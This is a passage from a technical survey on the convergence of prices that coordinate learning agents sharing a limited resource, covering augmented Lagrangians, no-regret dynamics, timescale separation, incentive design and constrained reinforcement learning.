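ζ = ½ (μ + nρ) √(k_x / (n k_λ)).

The surcharge therefore has the same effect as curvature, even when μ is zero. In the original example, ρ = 0.92 is enough for a smooth return at equal speeds. The agents need no new information, since the price-setter can add the surcharge to the price and announce a single number. However, the price-setter must measure total use promptly, and an excessive surcharge makes agents overreact when they move in discrete steps. In the linear example with h = 0.1, the method converges for ρ between 0.1 and about 20.

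Qu and Li used an augmented Lagrangian to extend their theorem to cases where total use may fall below the limit. Their price rule is the ordinary one while the charge to agents is positive. When the charge is zero, the price decays in proportion to its own size, so it approaches zero without needing a floor. They conjecture that the ordinary rule with a floor does not converge exponentially. *On the Exponential Stability of Projected Primal-Dual Dynamics on a Riemannian Manifold* (2019) obtains exponential convergence with a floor by using a different measure of distance in the dynamics, according to Tang, Qu and Li's *Semi-Global Exponential Stability of Augmented Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics for Constrained Convex Optimization* (2019).

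The guaranteed rates for the augmented version can be very low. In the example with equal speeds and ρ = 0.5, Qu and Li's formula gives a rate of 1/160, while the true rate near equilibrium is 1. Ding and Jovanović (2019), in *Global exponential stability of primal-dual gradient flow dynamics*, derived a tighter bound that gives 1/4 in the same case. Their proof also covers objectives with kinks. In one of their simulations, convergence slowed once the surcharge weight ρ fell below 0.5.

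These guarantees hold from any starting point. For more general problems with nonlinear constraints, Tang and colleagues proved exponential convergence, but at a rate that may depend on the starting distance from the solution. They also constructed a quadratic problem in which no single rate works for every starting point, because of a constraint that does not bind at the solution.

The running example shows that the starting price can strongly affect convergence time when agents cannot use negative amounts. If the price starts at 100, both agents soon use nothing. The price then falls at its maximum rate, 6k_λ per unit of time, regardless of how far it is from equilibrium. Starting from 1,000 therefore takes roughly ten times as long. If convergence were exponential at a fixed rate, each tenfold increase in distance would add only a constant amount of time.

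The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, obtains damping by looking one step ahead. In the version for Scarf's economy, only the price-setter took trial steps. Here the agents take them too, and each round has two stages:

1. Starting from the current use and price, the agents and the price-setter calculate a trial step in the ordinary way.
2. They return to where they started and take the real step, using the marginal utilities, price and total use from the trial point.

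In the linear example, the trial price is λ + h(total use − C), so agent 2 faces the same charge as under an augmented Lagrangian with ρ = h. This charge alone would only cancel the outward spiral. But the price-setter also bases its move on the lower use that a high price is about to cause. Together, the two corrections multiply the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴ each round, which is below 1 for any step size h below 1.

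The method needs a second exchange of prices and quantities in every round. Agents must also be able to report how much they would use, and how much they would value using a little more, at a point they have not reached. An agent with a formula for its utility can do this easily. An agent that learns only by acting would have to try out the quantities, and its trial use would count towards the shared limit.

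Optimistic steps avoid the trial by assuming that the latest change will continue. The agent replaces the current price λ_t with 2λ_t − λ_{t−1}, which adds the last price change to the current price. That change was h times the previous excess use, so the agent again pays a surcharge on the excess, but one round late. The price-setter extrapolates total use in the same way, and agents with curved utilities extrapolate their marginal utility. Both sides need to remember only one earlier round. However, the largest safe step is smaller than with a trial. In the linear example, optimistic steps converge for h below about 0.58.

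The table compares the methods in the linear example. Agent 2 starts with 3 units at a price of 4, a distance of 1 from equilibrium. Both sides move simultaneously with h = 0.1.

| Method | Price the agent responds to | Distance after 100 rounds | Additional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | Current price | 1.64 | None |
| Augmented Lagrangian, ρ = 1 | Current price plus excess use | 0.01 | Current excess use, included in the announced price |
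| Extragradient | Trial price | 0.61 | Responses to a trial price in every round |
| Optimistic steps | Current price plus its last change | 0.61 | Price and total use from the previous round |

The augmented Lagrangian is much faster here because the price-setter can choose ρ separately from the step size h. The damping from extragradient and optimistic steps depends on h. Halving h halves the distance the system moves in each round but cuts the damping per round to about a quarter.

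## Agents that run no-regret learning

The convergence proofs for gradient responders assume that the price-setter and all the agents follow particular rules. A no-regret learner comes with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of prices. Agent i earns uᵢ(x) − λ_t x if it uses x units in round t. Its regret after T rounds is the extra payoff that the best fixed quantity would have earned at the same prices:

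Rᵢ = max over x of Σ_t [uᵢ(x) − λ_t x] − (the payoff that the agent actually earned).

An algorithm has no regret if Rᵢ grows more slowly than T, so that any average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The benchmark takes the prices as given, although different quantities would have led to different prices.

Online mirror descent is the standard family of such algorithms. Each agent keeps a running score y, adds its current marginal payoff times a step size to that score, and then chooses the permitted x that maximises

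y · x − ψ(x).

The regulariser ψ is a strictly convex function that keeps the agent from switching entirely to the option with the highest score. With ψ(x) = x²/2, the agent uses y units, or the nearest permitted quantity, and this update amounts to a gradient step. An agent that picks among separate options can instead choose a probability for each, with the negative entropy of those probabilities as ψ. This gives the multiplicative weights algorithm, in which each option's probability is proportional to e^score.

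Suppose agent 2 values each unit at 4, as in the linear example, and buys either 0 or 4 units. At a price of 3, buying earns it 4. With a step size of 0.1, the score for buying rises by 0.4 and the odds of buying grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.49, so a 50% probability of buying becomes about 60%. A price of 5 in the next round would undo the change.

### Average behaviour approaches the optimum

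The price-setter can also be a no-regret learner. If its payoff in round t is λ_t(X_t − C), where X_t is total use, then the ordinary price rule is gradient ascent on that payoff. When prices stay between 0 and a cap Λ, step sizes of order 1/√T keep its regret R_P to order √T.

Let f_t be the agents' total utility in round t and f* the best total utility within the limit. Each agent could have used its share of the best allocation in every round. That allocation respects the limit and prices are never negative, so if the agents' regrets add up to R_A,

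Σ_t [f_t − λ_t(X_t − C)] ≥ T f* − R_A.

The price-setter could have charged any fixed λ up to Λ, so

Σ_t λ_t(X_t − C) ≥ λ Σ_t (X_t − C) − R_P.

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by T gives

average utility ≥ f* + λ × average excess use − (R_A + R_P)/T.

At λ = 0, this means that average utility falls short of the optimum by no more than the combined regret per round. Strong duality adds an upper bound, since average utility cannot exceed f* + λ* × average excess use, where λ* is the equilibrium price. With λ = Λ and a cap above λ*, the two bounds together give

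average excess use ≤ (R_A + R_P) / (T(Λ − λ*)).

In the original example, f* is 22 and λ* is 2. If prices can rise to 6 and combined regret is 0.1 per round, average utility is at least 21.9 and average use exceeds capacity by at most 0.025 units. Because this is average use, spare capacity in some rounds may be offsetting overuse in others.

The proof holds even if the agents use different algorithms and don't know which ones the others use. It also covers optimal responders. An agent that sees the price and then plays its best response does at least as well in every round as any fixed quantity would, so its regret is never positive. This is why averages converged in the earlier examples where optimal responders kept switching between extremes.

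### Cycling and chaos in current behaviour

Low regret does not imply that current behaviour settles. In the linear example, agent 1 takes 4 of the 6 units, which leaves 2 for agent 2. Suppose agent 2 can buy either 0 or 4 units, and the price-setter can set a price of either 3 or 5. Agent 2 gains 4 by buying at the low price and loses 4 by buying at the high one. If agent 2 buys, the high price is better for the price-setter by 4; if it does not, the low price is better by 4. Their interests are exactly opposed, as in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both choose each option half the time, so agent 2 buys 2 units on average and the average price is 4.

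Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, studied two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions and an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability. They proved that learners do not reach such an equilibrium when both players learn in continuous time by a version of mirror descent, possibly with different regularisers. Instead, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Each player's average regret still shrinks in proportion to 1/t, faster than the 1/√t that discrete-time learners can guarantee in the worst case.

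The example shows how this happens. Let q be the probability that agent 2 buys and r the probability of the high price. If both sides use multiplicative weights in continuous time, the product

q(1 − q) r(1 − r)

never changes, much as the product of the three prices stays constant in Scarf's economy. At equilibrium it equals 0.0625. If q starts at 0.8 and r at 0.5, it equals 0.04, so the path can never reach equilibrium. Agent 2's expected use swings between 0.8 and 3.2 units for ever.

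For the general proof, Mertikopoulos and colleagues found a similar conserved quantity, which keeps the differences between a player's scores bounded. They also showed that any set of starting scores keeps its volume as the scores change. By a theorem of Poincaré, almost every path of a bounded system that preserves volume keeps returning to where it began. The same result holds for networks of players who compete in pairs, again if some equilibrium uses every action. In two-player games where no equilibrium does, the players drop the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep circling among the rest. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which neither player randomises.

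Learning in rounds is less orderly. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved that when players in a zero-sum game use multiplicative weights with a small constant step size ε, the volume of a set of starting scores grows exponentially for as long as every action keeps some minimum probability. The result excludes trivial games in which both players have a dominant strategy. Two runs that start almost identically can therefore end up with very different scores. A small difference doubles within a number of rounds that is at most of order 1/ε². In the example with ε = 0.05, their formula gives volume growth of about 1% per round near equilibrium, so the volume doubles in about 70 rounds.

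Expansion also pushes play towards extremes. Every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it from which some action's probability eventually falls below the chosen minimum. Cheung and Piliouras prove this even for suitable step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, the usual schedule for keeping regret low. In the example, the path spirals outwards until agent 2 swings between buying almost nothing and almost 4 units. But the chaos is in the scores, which can differ greatly while behaviour barely changes. Whether the score in favour of buying is 10 or 20, a purchase is practically certain.

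Payoffs in these games are linear in each player's probabilities, so the dynamics lack the damping that curved utilities or optimistic steps provide. In the original example, gradient steps that shrink over time also have no regret, but they converge. A price-setter therefore cannot determine from a regret bound alone whether use will settle.

### Agents that affect one another directly

The averaging proof assumed that agents affect one another only through the price. But competing firms and drivers on a shared road also affect one another's payoffs directly. In these settings, low regret guarantees only that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint behaviour where no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that this set can be large, and that some of these equilibria use only actions that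 are worse than an alternative whatever the other agents do.

A Nash equilibrium is more demanding, because it requires that no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. Under a shared limit, the changes open to one agent depend on how much the others use. A generalised Nash equilibrium is an allocation within the limit where no agent can gain by a change that stays within the limit. In the original example without a price, 2 units for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2 is one such equilibrium, since agent 1 wants more but no capacity is left. Another is 6 units for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2, as is every division of the 6 units between these two.

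A variational Nash equilibrium is a generalised Nash equilibrium at which all agents face the same shadow price. Formally, if vᵢ is agent i's marginal utility from its own use, the allocation x* must satisfy

Σ vᵢ(x*)(xᵢ − xᵢ*) ≤ 0 for every allocation x within the limit.

In the example, only the division into 4 and 2 qualifies. It yields a total utility of 22, compared with 18 at either end of the range.

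If agents affect one another's utility, even the variational equilibrium may be inefficient. Suppose crowding reduces each agent's utility by c·x₁x₂, with c = 0.5. The variational equilibrium then gives 5 units to agent 1 and 1 unit to agent 2, at a price of 0.5, for a total utility of 16. Giving all 6 units to agent 1 would raise the total to 18. The price makes each agent account for scarce capacity, but not for the crowding it imposes on the other agent.

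### A price computed from congestion alone

Tampubolon and Boche (2020), in *Coordinated Online Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Coupled Constraints*, designed a pricing scheme that leads online learners to the variational equilibrium. The agents use mirror descent, but each observes its marginal utility only with random errors. The errors average zero given everything that has happened so far, and their variance is finite. In round n, with step size γ_n, each agent adds

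γ_n × (noisy marginal utility − price)

to its score. The price-setter needs to know only its own last price and the current congestion:

λ ← max(0, λ + γ_n(total use − C − α_n λ)).

With several resources, each can set its own price this way, at the same time as the agents move. Agents and prices use the same step sizes, so the scheme does not require agents to adapt faster than prices.

The term α_n λ lowers the price in proportion to its size. In *Pricing Mechanism for Resource Sustainability in Competitive Online Learning Multi-Agent Systems*, Tampubolon and Boche (2019) motivated this kind of damping with a thought experiment. If prices weigh too heavily in the agents' decisions, all the agents move to the least congested resource because it is the cheapest. That resource then becomes congested and expensive, so they all move to another.

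The damping has to fade because permanent damping would leave the price too low. In the original example, a constant α of 0.1 would make the price settle at about 1.90 instead of 2, with total use of 6.19. The 2020 scheme therefore sets α_n to a multiple of γ_n. The multiple must exceed a threshold, which is 4 in the example if the agents use the regulariser x²/2.

Step sizes of order n^(−p) determine what the scheme guarantees:

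| Exponent p | Current use | Average use, weighted by step size |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2, up to 1 | Converges with probability 1 | Converges with probability 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Open | Converges; expected violation of order ln^(3/2)(n)/√n |
| Above 0, below 1/2 | Open | Converges |

The boundary at 1/2 comes from the noise. Its accumulated effect depends on the sum of the squared steps, which is finite only if p is above 1/2. In addition, p must be at most 1 so that the steps add up to infinity and the agents can reach the equilibrium from any starting point.

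As with optimal responders, a bound on the price gives a bound on the average excess. Tampubolon and Boche show that the price grows slowly enough for the average excess to vanish. Ignoring constants, the bound on that excess is 0.28 after 10,000 rounds and 0.05 after a million.

The scheme was tested in simulations with up to 100 agents dividing tasks among up to 50 resources. It reduced both constraint violations and the agents' average losses compared with no pricing. Violations in current use shrank more slowly than violations in average use. The simulations used p = 1/2, a value for which the theory does not establish whether current use converges. A rival method, which needs two consecutive congestion readings for each price update, reduced violations further but increased the agents' losses.

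### What monotonicity contributes

All the convergence results in the table assume that marginal utilities are strictly monotone. For any two different allocations x and z,

Σ (xᵢ − zᵢ)(vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(z)) < 0.

This condition extends the idea of diminishing marginal utility to a whole population. It ensures that the agents' marginal utilities, taken together, always point back towards the variational equilibrium z. Noise may push the agents away in a particular round, but unlike the pull towards z, it doesn't accumulate over time.

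Concavity in each agent's own use does not guarantee monotonicity, although Tampubolon and Boche remark that it does. With the crowding term c·x₁x₂, both utilities are concave in the agent's own use for every c, but strict monotonicity holds only for c between −1 and 1. At c = 2, the example has one equilibrium where agent 1 uses 6 units and agent 2 none, and another where agent 1 uses none and agent 2 uses 4. Total utility is 18 at the first and 8 at the second. A third equilibrium lies between them but is unstable, so the starting point determines which of the other two gradient learners reach. The price is zero at both stable equilibria because neither exceeds the capacity, so the price-setter cannot move the agents from the worse one to the better.

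The proof for current use also has a gap. Tampubolon and Boche treat the combined system of use and price as strictly monotone, but the sum above is zero when use is at equilibrium and only the price is wrong. An argument like LaSalle's principle, which closed the same gap in continuous time, could probably complete the proof, but they do not give one.

### Automated bidders and efficiency without convergence

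Online advertising offers evidence on how well a market can work if its learners never settle. Advertisers let software bid for them in thousands of auctions a day, subject to a budget. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, analysed bidders that each keep a multiplier μ and bid v/(1 + μ) for an advertising slot worth v. After every auction, the software updates

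μ ← μ + ε(amount spent − target spending per round),

and keeps μ between zero and an upper bound. This is the familiar price rule with money as the scarce resource. Here, however, each bidder has its own limit and its own shadow price, and the bidders affect one another through the auctions.

Gaitonde and colleagues measure efficiency by liquid welfare, which counts the value each bidder obtains, up to its budget. If all bidders use this rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, minus an error that grows roughly like √T. The proof does not require bids to converge. It covers first-price and second-price auctions, among others, and allows bidders' values to be correlated within a round but not across rounds. One half is the best fraction that can be guaranteed in general, even at a pure Nash equilibrium of a truthful auction, and finding such an equilibrium is computationally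 hard in second-price auctions.

The update rule suggests why the result holds. While μ is positive, a bidder spends roughly what its budget allows, at about its target rate. When μ is zero, it bids its full value, and if it still loses, the winner pays at least that much. In both cases, payments cover the value that the bidder misses. Payments never exceed liquid welfare, so the best possible liquid welfare is at most about twice the amount achieved.

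This result requires more than low regret. Gaitonde and colleagues show that in repeated auctions with budgets, low individual regret does not limit how much liquid welfare is lost. In their simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing, Adam, a widely used gradient method, achieved lower regret than the pacing rule but also lower liquid welfare.

Other bidding software must earn a minimum return on what it spends. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) found that systems of such bidders can have two stable outcomes, cycle exactly, or nearly cycle without ever repeating. They also proved that these systems can simulate Boolean logic gates, which suggests that predicting the bids in a large market may be as hard as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. Efficiency may be easier to guarantee than predictability for these bidders too. According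 to Gaitonde and colleagues, their bound of one half was later extended by Lucier and others to bidders with both budgets and return requirements, using a generalised pacing rule.

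## Letting the agents learn faster than the price moves

Learners and a price can keep changing indefinitely because each adapts to the other. A price-setter can prevent this by changing the price so slowly that the agents have almost finished adapting before it moves much. The agents then respond nearly optimally, so the guarantees for optimal responders can be used again. This approach, called timescale separation, is the main general way to prove convergence for learning agents because it does not depend on a particular learning algorithm.

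### Borkar's two-timescale theorem

The theorem behind the approach dates from 1997. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates it before extending it. It concerns two processes that run at the same time. In round n, the agents change their use x by a step size a_n times a direction that depends on x and λ. The price-setter changes λ by a step size b_n times the excess use. Both may work from noisy observations. For prices, the conditions are:

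- The ratio b_n/a_n goes to zero, so the price becomes ever slower relative to the agents.
- Each sequence of step sizes adds up to infinity, but the squares of the steps have a finite sum.
- At any fixed price, the learning process, run in continuous time, converges from every starting point to a single response x*(λ). This response is Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most a constant times the change in price.
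- If the agents always used x*(λ), a continuously moving price would converge to a single value λ* from every starting point.
- Use and price stay bounded, both directions of movement are Lipschitz, and the noise averages zero given the past, with a variance that grows no faster than the square of the variables.

The price then converges to λ* and the agents' use converges to x*(λ*), with probability 1. Regret bounds could not guarantee this convergence of current behaviour.

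The proof analyzes the same run on two timescales. On the agents' timescale, the price moves at a relative speed of b_n/a_n, so it eventually becomes almost constant, and the agents approach their optimal response to it, x*(λ). On the price-setter's timescale, the agents are always close to x*(λ), so the price moves as if they responded optimally, up to a vanishing error.

In the example with a capacity of 6, gradient learners who face a fixed price λ settle at their best responses, 6 − λ and 4 − λ. The slow price therefore follows λ′ = 4 − 2λ and converges to 2. In general, when utilities are strongly concave and the equilibrium price is unique, learners reach the same outcome as optimal responders, because the slow price moves downhill on g in both cases. The price-setter does not need to know the step-size limit for optimal responders, since shrinking steps eventually fall below it.

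The agents' steps can take many rounds to become large enough relative to the price steps. For example, step sizes of n^(−0.6) for the agents and n^(−0.9) for the price in round n satisfy the conditions, and the ratio between them is n^0.3. This ratio takes 1,024 rounds to reach 8, the value at which the two-agent example stops oscillating. A hundred agents need a ratio of 400, which takes about 470 million rounds.

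Borkar notes that the boundedness condition usually requires its own proof. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) points out that a learning process can contract on average and still make large excursions in individual updates. Forcing the variables back into a bounded region solves this, and many shared-resource systems already have such a region because they cap both use and price. The noise condition is too strict for an agent whose actions affect the situations it meets next, because its errors are then correlated over time. Borkar's extension and *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allow for such errors.

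The requirement of a single Lipschitz response is more restrictive. Strong monotonicity guarantees such a response, according to *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (2026), but linear utilities do not. In the linear example, agent 2's demand jumps at a price of 4, and slowing the price by a fixed factor does not stop the circling described earlier. If agent 2 adapts a hundred times as fast as the price, its use swings ten times as far as the price does, so a price moving between 3.8 and 4.2 sends its use from 0 to 4 units and back. If an agent keeps some randomness in its choices, so that its probability of buying falls gradually as the price rises, its expected use is a Lipschitz function of the price.

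### Charging agents for the costs they impose on others

Borkar's theorem also covers prices that do not come from a shared limit. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, apply it to agents who affect one another directly, where a common shadow price can leave the outcome inefficient. They charge each agent its own price per unit, based on its externality, which is the marginal social cost of its action minus the marginal cost to the agent itself. In each round, the price-setter moves the charge part of the way towards the current externality:

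pᵢ ← (1 − b_n) pᵢ + b_n eᵢ(x).

Suppose the two agents in the running example have no capacity limit, but crowding lowers each agent's utility by x₁x₂/4. Without charges, they use 5.33 and 2.67 units, for a total utility of 17.8. The externality-based charges settle at 0.33 per unit for agent 1 and 1.33 per unit for agent 2. Agent 1 still uses 5.33 units, agent 2 cuts back to 1.33, and total utility rises to 18.7, the highest possible. Agent 2's charge is four times agent 1's because agent 2 crowds the heavier user.

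When the charges stop changing, each agent's private marginal cost, including the charge, equals the marginal social cost, so the agents' Nash equilibrium satisfies the conditions for a social optimum. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that exactly one set of charges has this property when social cost is strictly convex, the agents' choices are bounded, and each set of charges leads to a single equilibrium that varies smoothly with the charges.

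Other designs adjust charges by following the slope of the social cost at equilibrium, and they can get stuck. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two parallel roads, where the delay on each equals the share of drivers using it. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone takes the road with the lower toll. A small change in either toll then changes no one's route, so the slope is zero and the tolls do not change, leaving total delay at twice its minimum. The externality rule instead raises the toll on the crowded road and lowers the toll on the empty one until both settle at 0.5.

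The scheme allows any learning rule that converges to the Nash equilibrium from every starting point while the charges are fixed. Gradient methods qualify in many games with continuous actions. Fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the average of past play, qualifies in zero-sum games and in potential games, where a single function tracks every agent's incentives. Multiplicative weights generally does not qualify in zero-sum games, because play can cycle even if the charges never change. Slowing the price does not prevent this cycling, which comes from the agents' interaction with one another rather than with the price. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, observe that the scheme cannot converge if the agents do not converge at fixed charges.

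The price-setter also needs to know each agent's marginal cost at its current behaviour, not just total use, although it doesn't need the whole cost function. In some energy systems, the agents affect one another only through a public cost, such as the cost of supplying their combined demand. The externality is then the slope of that public cost, so the price-setter doesn't need to know the agents' private costs.

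The starting points from which the charges converge depend on the game. In aggregative games, an agent's cost depends on its own action and a weighted sum of the others' actions. For such games with quadratic costs, Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the charges converge from every starting point if a matrix of the agents' own curvatures and mutual effects is symmetric and positive definite. For two agents with curvature 1 and a crowding term c·x₁x₂, this condition requires c to lie between −1 and 1, the same range that gave strict monotonicity earlier.

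In routing games, they prove only local convergence. The tolls must start near their optimal values and the traffic near its equilibrium, and every route that ties for cheapest at the optimum must carry some traffic. The price step must also be small relative to the drivers' step from the first round, not just eventually, because large early price changes could move the tolls out of the region where the proof applies.

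### Fast tolls and slow drivers

Prices can also move faster than the agents learn. In *Distributed Dynamic Pricing of Multiscale Transportation Networks* (Como and Maggistro, 2019), the toll on each road responds instantly to the current flow, while drivers' route preferences shift slowly, at rate η, towards the routes that look cheapest. Traffic adjusts quickly to those preferences.

Como and Maggistro prove that, for almost any initial traffic, the flows eventually stay within a distance δ(η) of an equilibrium, and that δ(η) goes to zero as η does. Because drivers choose with some randomness, this equilibrium differs slightly from a Wardrop equilibrium, where no driver could find a route with a lower sum of delay and toll. The difference disappears as the randomness does. If each toll equals the flow times the rate at which delay rises with flow, the Wardrop equilibrium also minimises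 total travel time. The proof assumes a single origin and destination, demand below the network's capacity, and flow that rises with traffic density, which excludes heavy congestion. Unlike Borkar's theorem, the result does not guarantee exact convergence, because η stays fixed.

A fast toll is safe here because it depends only on current traffic. A shadow price accumulates past excess use, so it can remain too high after use has fallen. Suppose the price-setter in the original example instead charged λ = total use − 4 at every moment. Total use would approach 6 without oscillating, whatever the agents' speed. But if agent 1's utility rose from 6x₁ − x₁²/2 to 8x₁ − x₁²/2, total use would settle at 6.67, above the limit of 6. An accumulating price would keep rising until use returned to the limit. The road tolls do not need to track past use because they reflect the cost of delay and do not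 have to enforce a fixed limit.

Instant tolls depend on fresh information. In Como and Maggistro's simulations with η = 0.1, traffic converged when drivers' information was up to 9 time units old, but oscillated beyond that. Constant tolls avoided oscillations at every delay tested. However, setting constant tolls correctly requires knowing demand in advance, and when information was current, traffic converged more slowly under them.

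### Where the conditions fail

If the agents have several possible responses to one price, the outcome can depend on where they start. In the earlier case with a crowding term of 2x₁x₂, either agent can crowd the other out. If the capacity is reduced to 5 and agent 1 crowds out agent 2, the price rises to 1 and agent 1 uses 5 units. If agent 2 crowds out agent 1 instead, the price stays at 0 and agent 2 uses 4 units. Total utility is 17.5 in the first outcome and 8 in the second. A price-setter can avoid the second outcome by starting with a price above 2, because agent 2 cannot keep agent 1 out above that price.

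For cases like this, Borkar replaces the equation for the slow price with a differential inclusion, which gives a set of possible directions at each price. His result describes the sets in which the price can end up, but not a single limit. It is still an open problem which of the possible responses noise would lead to.

The required order of speeds can also reverse by accident. An agent that averages all its experience gives the nth observation a weight of 1/n, so its steps shrink. If the price-setter's step stays constant, the ratio of its step to the agent's, b_n/a_n, grows without limit. The two-agent example still converges in a continuous-time approximation, but the price swings shrink only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving them takes sixteen times as many rounds. The price-setter could restore the required order with steps of 1/(n ln n), but these are so small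 that the rounds between the millionth and the trillionth would remove only three quarters of the remaining price error.

The price also has to move slowly relative to the slowest agent, which is a problem when agents learn at very different speeds. Suppose agent 2 adapts much faster than the price and agent 1 much more slowly. At a price of 0, agent 2 starts with 4 units and agent 1 with 6. As the price rises towards 4, agent 2 gives up nearly all its use while agent 1 has barely reacted. Total utility is then about 18 instead of 22, and agent 2 gets its share back only as agent 1 learns. If agent 1 had started with 8 units, use would stay above the limit even if agent 2 gave up everything, and the price would keep climbing until agent 1 responded.

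A price-setter who does not know how fast the agents learn cannot tell whether the price is changing slowly enough. At a price speed of 1, the system returns smoothly to equilibrium if two agents adapt at a speed of 8. If they adapt at 0.8, the price oscillates, and each swing is about 35% as large as the one before. An extremely slow price would be safe in either case, but it would let overuse last longer. The price-setter could instead estimate the agents' speed by holding the price still after a change and timing how long use takes to settle, though the estimate only holds if their speed stays the same afterwards.

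### Finite speed ratios

If the steps shrink over time, the price eventually moves too slowly to follow changes in the environment. With steps of n^(−0.9), the price step is about 0.000004 after a million rounds. If the capacity changed at that point, the price in the two-agent example would need about 87,000 rounds to cover half the distance to its new equilibrium. A price-setter in a changing environment therefore needs constant steps and must know how much faster the agents have to learn than the price moves.

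Singular perturbation theory, which studies systems with fast and slow parts, can supply one. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, analyse a controller that steers a physical system by following the gradient of a cost. The system must approach a steady state exponentially whenever the controller's input is constant. In the pricing problem, the agents play the part of the system and the price is the input. The combination is stable if the controller's speed is below

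ε* = γ/(σL).

Here γ measures how quickly the fast system settles, σ how far a change in input disturbs it, and L how strongly the controller reacts to a system that has not yet settled. The proof shows that a weighted sum of the cost and the fast system's distance from its steady state keeps falling.

For n agents with curvature 1 who adjust at speed k_x, γ is k_x, while σ and L are both √n. The bound then requires a price speed below k_x/n, which is half the agents' speed in the two-agent example. At this limit the damping ratio is 1/2, so the price still overshoots, but each swing is about 16% as large as the one before. The bound is stricter than necessary, since the example converges at any ratio of speeds in continuous time. With curvature μ, the limit becomes μ²k_x/n.

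How cautious the bound is varies widely. Hauswirth and colleagues tested two randomly generated problems, each with 20 system variables and 5 inputs. One became unstable when the controller ran at more than 10 times the bound, the other only above 290 times. At 200 times the bound, the more tolerant system still converged, but much more slowly than the theory for an instantly settling system predicts. Performance therefore deteriorates well before the system becomes unstable. A price-setter can often estimate the constants by measuring how quickly the system settles, without a complete model of it.

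Methods that work when agents respond instantly can fail when the agents take time to settle. Hauswirth and colleagues show that subgradient control of even a one-variable system can switch back and forth forever around a kink in the cost. A version of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, whose friction fades over time, is also unstable in general. The heavy-ball method, a momentum method whose friction does not fade, has the same kind of stability bound as ordinary gradient control.

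The survey *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes bounds from singular perturbation theory as widely applicable but potentially very conservative. The less conservative alternatives it covers require linear systems and convex problems. Some newer methods avoid timescale separation. With a suitable cost structure, a controller in *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS* (2025) can follow a moving optimum without being slower than the system it controls. It uses a modified, nonsmooth form of gradient feedback, so the result does not apply to the ordinary price rule.

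## A reinforcement learning agent facing a moving price

Borkar's theorem requires agents whose response changes gradually with the price. A reinforcement learning agent often fails to meet this condition, even after it has fully learned its task, because its best policy stays the same over a range of prices and then changes abruptly. Most budgets fall between the amounts that the policies on either side of such a change would use.

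### Occupancy measures

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has states, actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. Taking action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep expected cost within a budget b.

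Reward can depend on the policy in awkward ways. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it turns right at two junctions in a row, and it turns right with probability q at each. Its expected reward is q², which is not concave in q. The occupancy measure avoids this problem by recording how often the policy takes each action in each state:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ × (probability of being in s and taking a at step t).

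These numbers add up to 1, so they are shares of discounted time. Average reward is Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), and average cost has the same form. At price λ, the agent therefore maximises

Σ d(s, a) [r(s, a) − λc(s, a)],

which is linear in d. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal at every price. At all but a few prices, every optimal policy also has the same average cost.

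As the price rises, the optimal policy jumps from corner to corner, and its cost falls in steps. A budget between two of these cost levels calls for a mixture of the two policies, but mixing them is optimal only when the price is exactly at the jump. The price therefore keeps moving back and forth across the jump, as it did with linear utilities.

### Two actions and a budget of one half

In the smallest example, the agent has two actions. Using the resource earns a reward of 1 and consumes one unit, and waiting does neither. The budget is 0.5 units per step. At price λ, an agent that uses the resource with probability p earns p(1 − λ) after paying, so it should always use the resource at prices below 1 and never at prices above 1. At a price of exactly 1, all values of p are equally good. The best policy within the budget is p = 0.5, but no price makes the agent prefer it to every other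 policy.

If the agent responds optimally and the price starts at 0 with η = 0.3, the price climbs by 0.15 per round to 1.05. It then alternates between 0.9 and 1.05, while the agent alternates between always using the resource and never using it. The agent's average use is 0.53 after 100 rounds and approaches 0.5, although p is never 0.5.

The cycle persists even when the agent learns gradually. Suppose the agent learns by multiplicative weights, starting from p = 0.5 and a price of 0. In continuous time, if the agent and the price adjust at the same speed, the price swings between 0 and 2 and p between about 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent learns eight times as fast as the price moves, p swings almost all the way from 0 to 1. The averages over a full cycle are correct in both cases.

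Fixing the price at its equilibrium value of 1 does not work either, because always using the resource is then also optimal. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this limitation of fixed rewards by making the price an input to the policy.

### Zero duality gap

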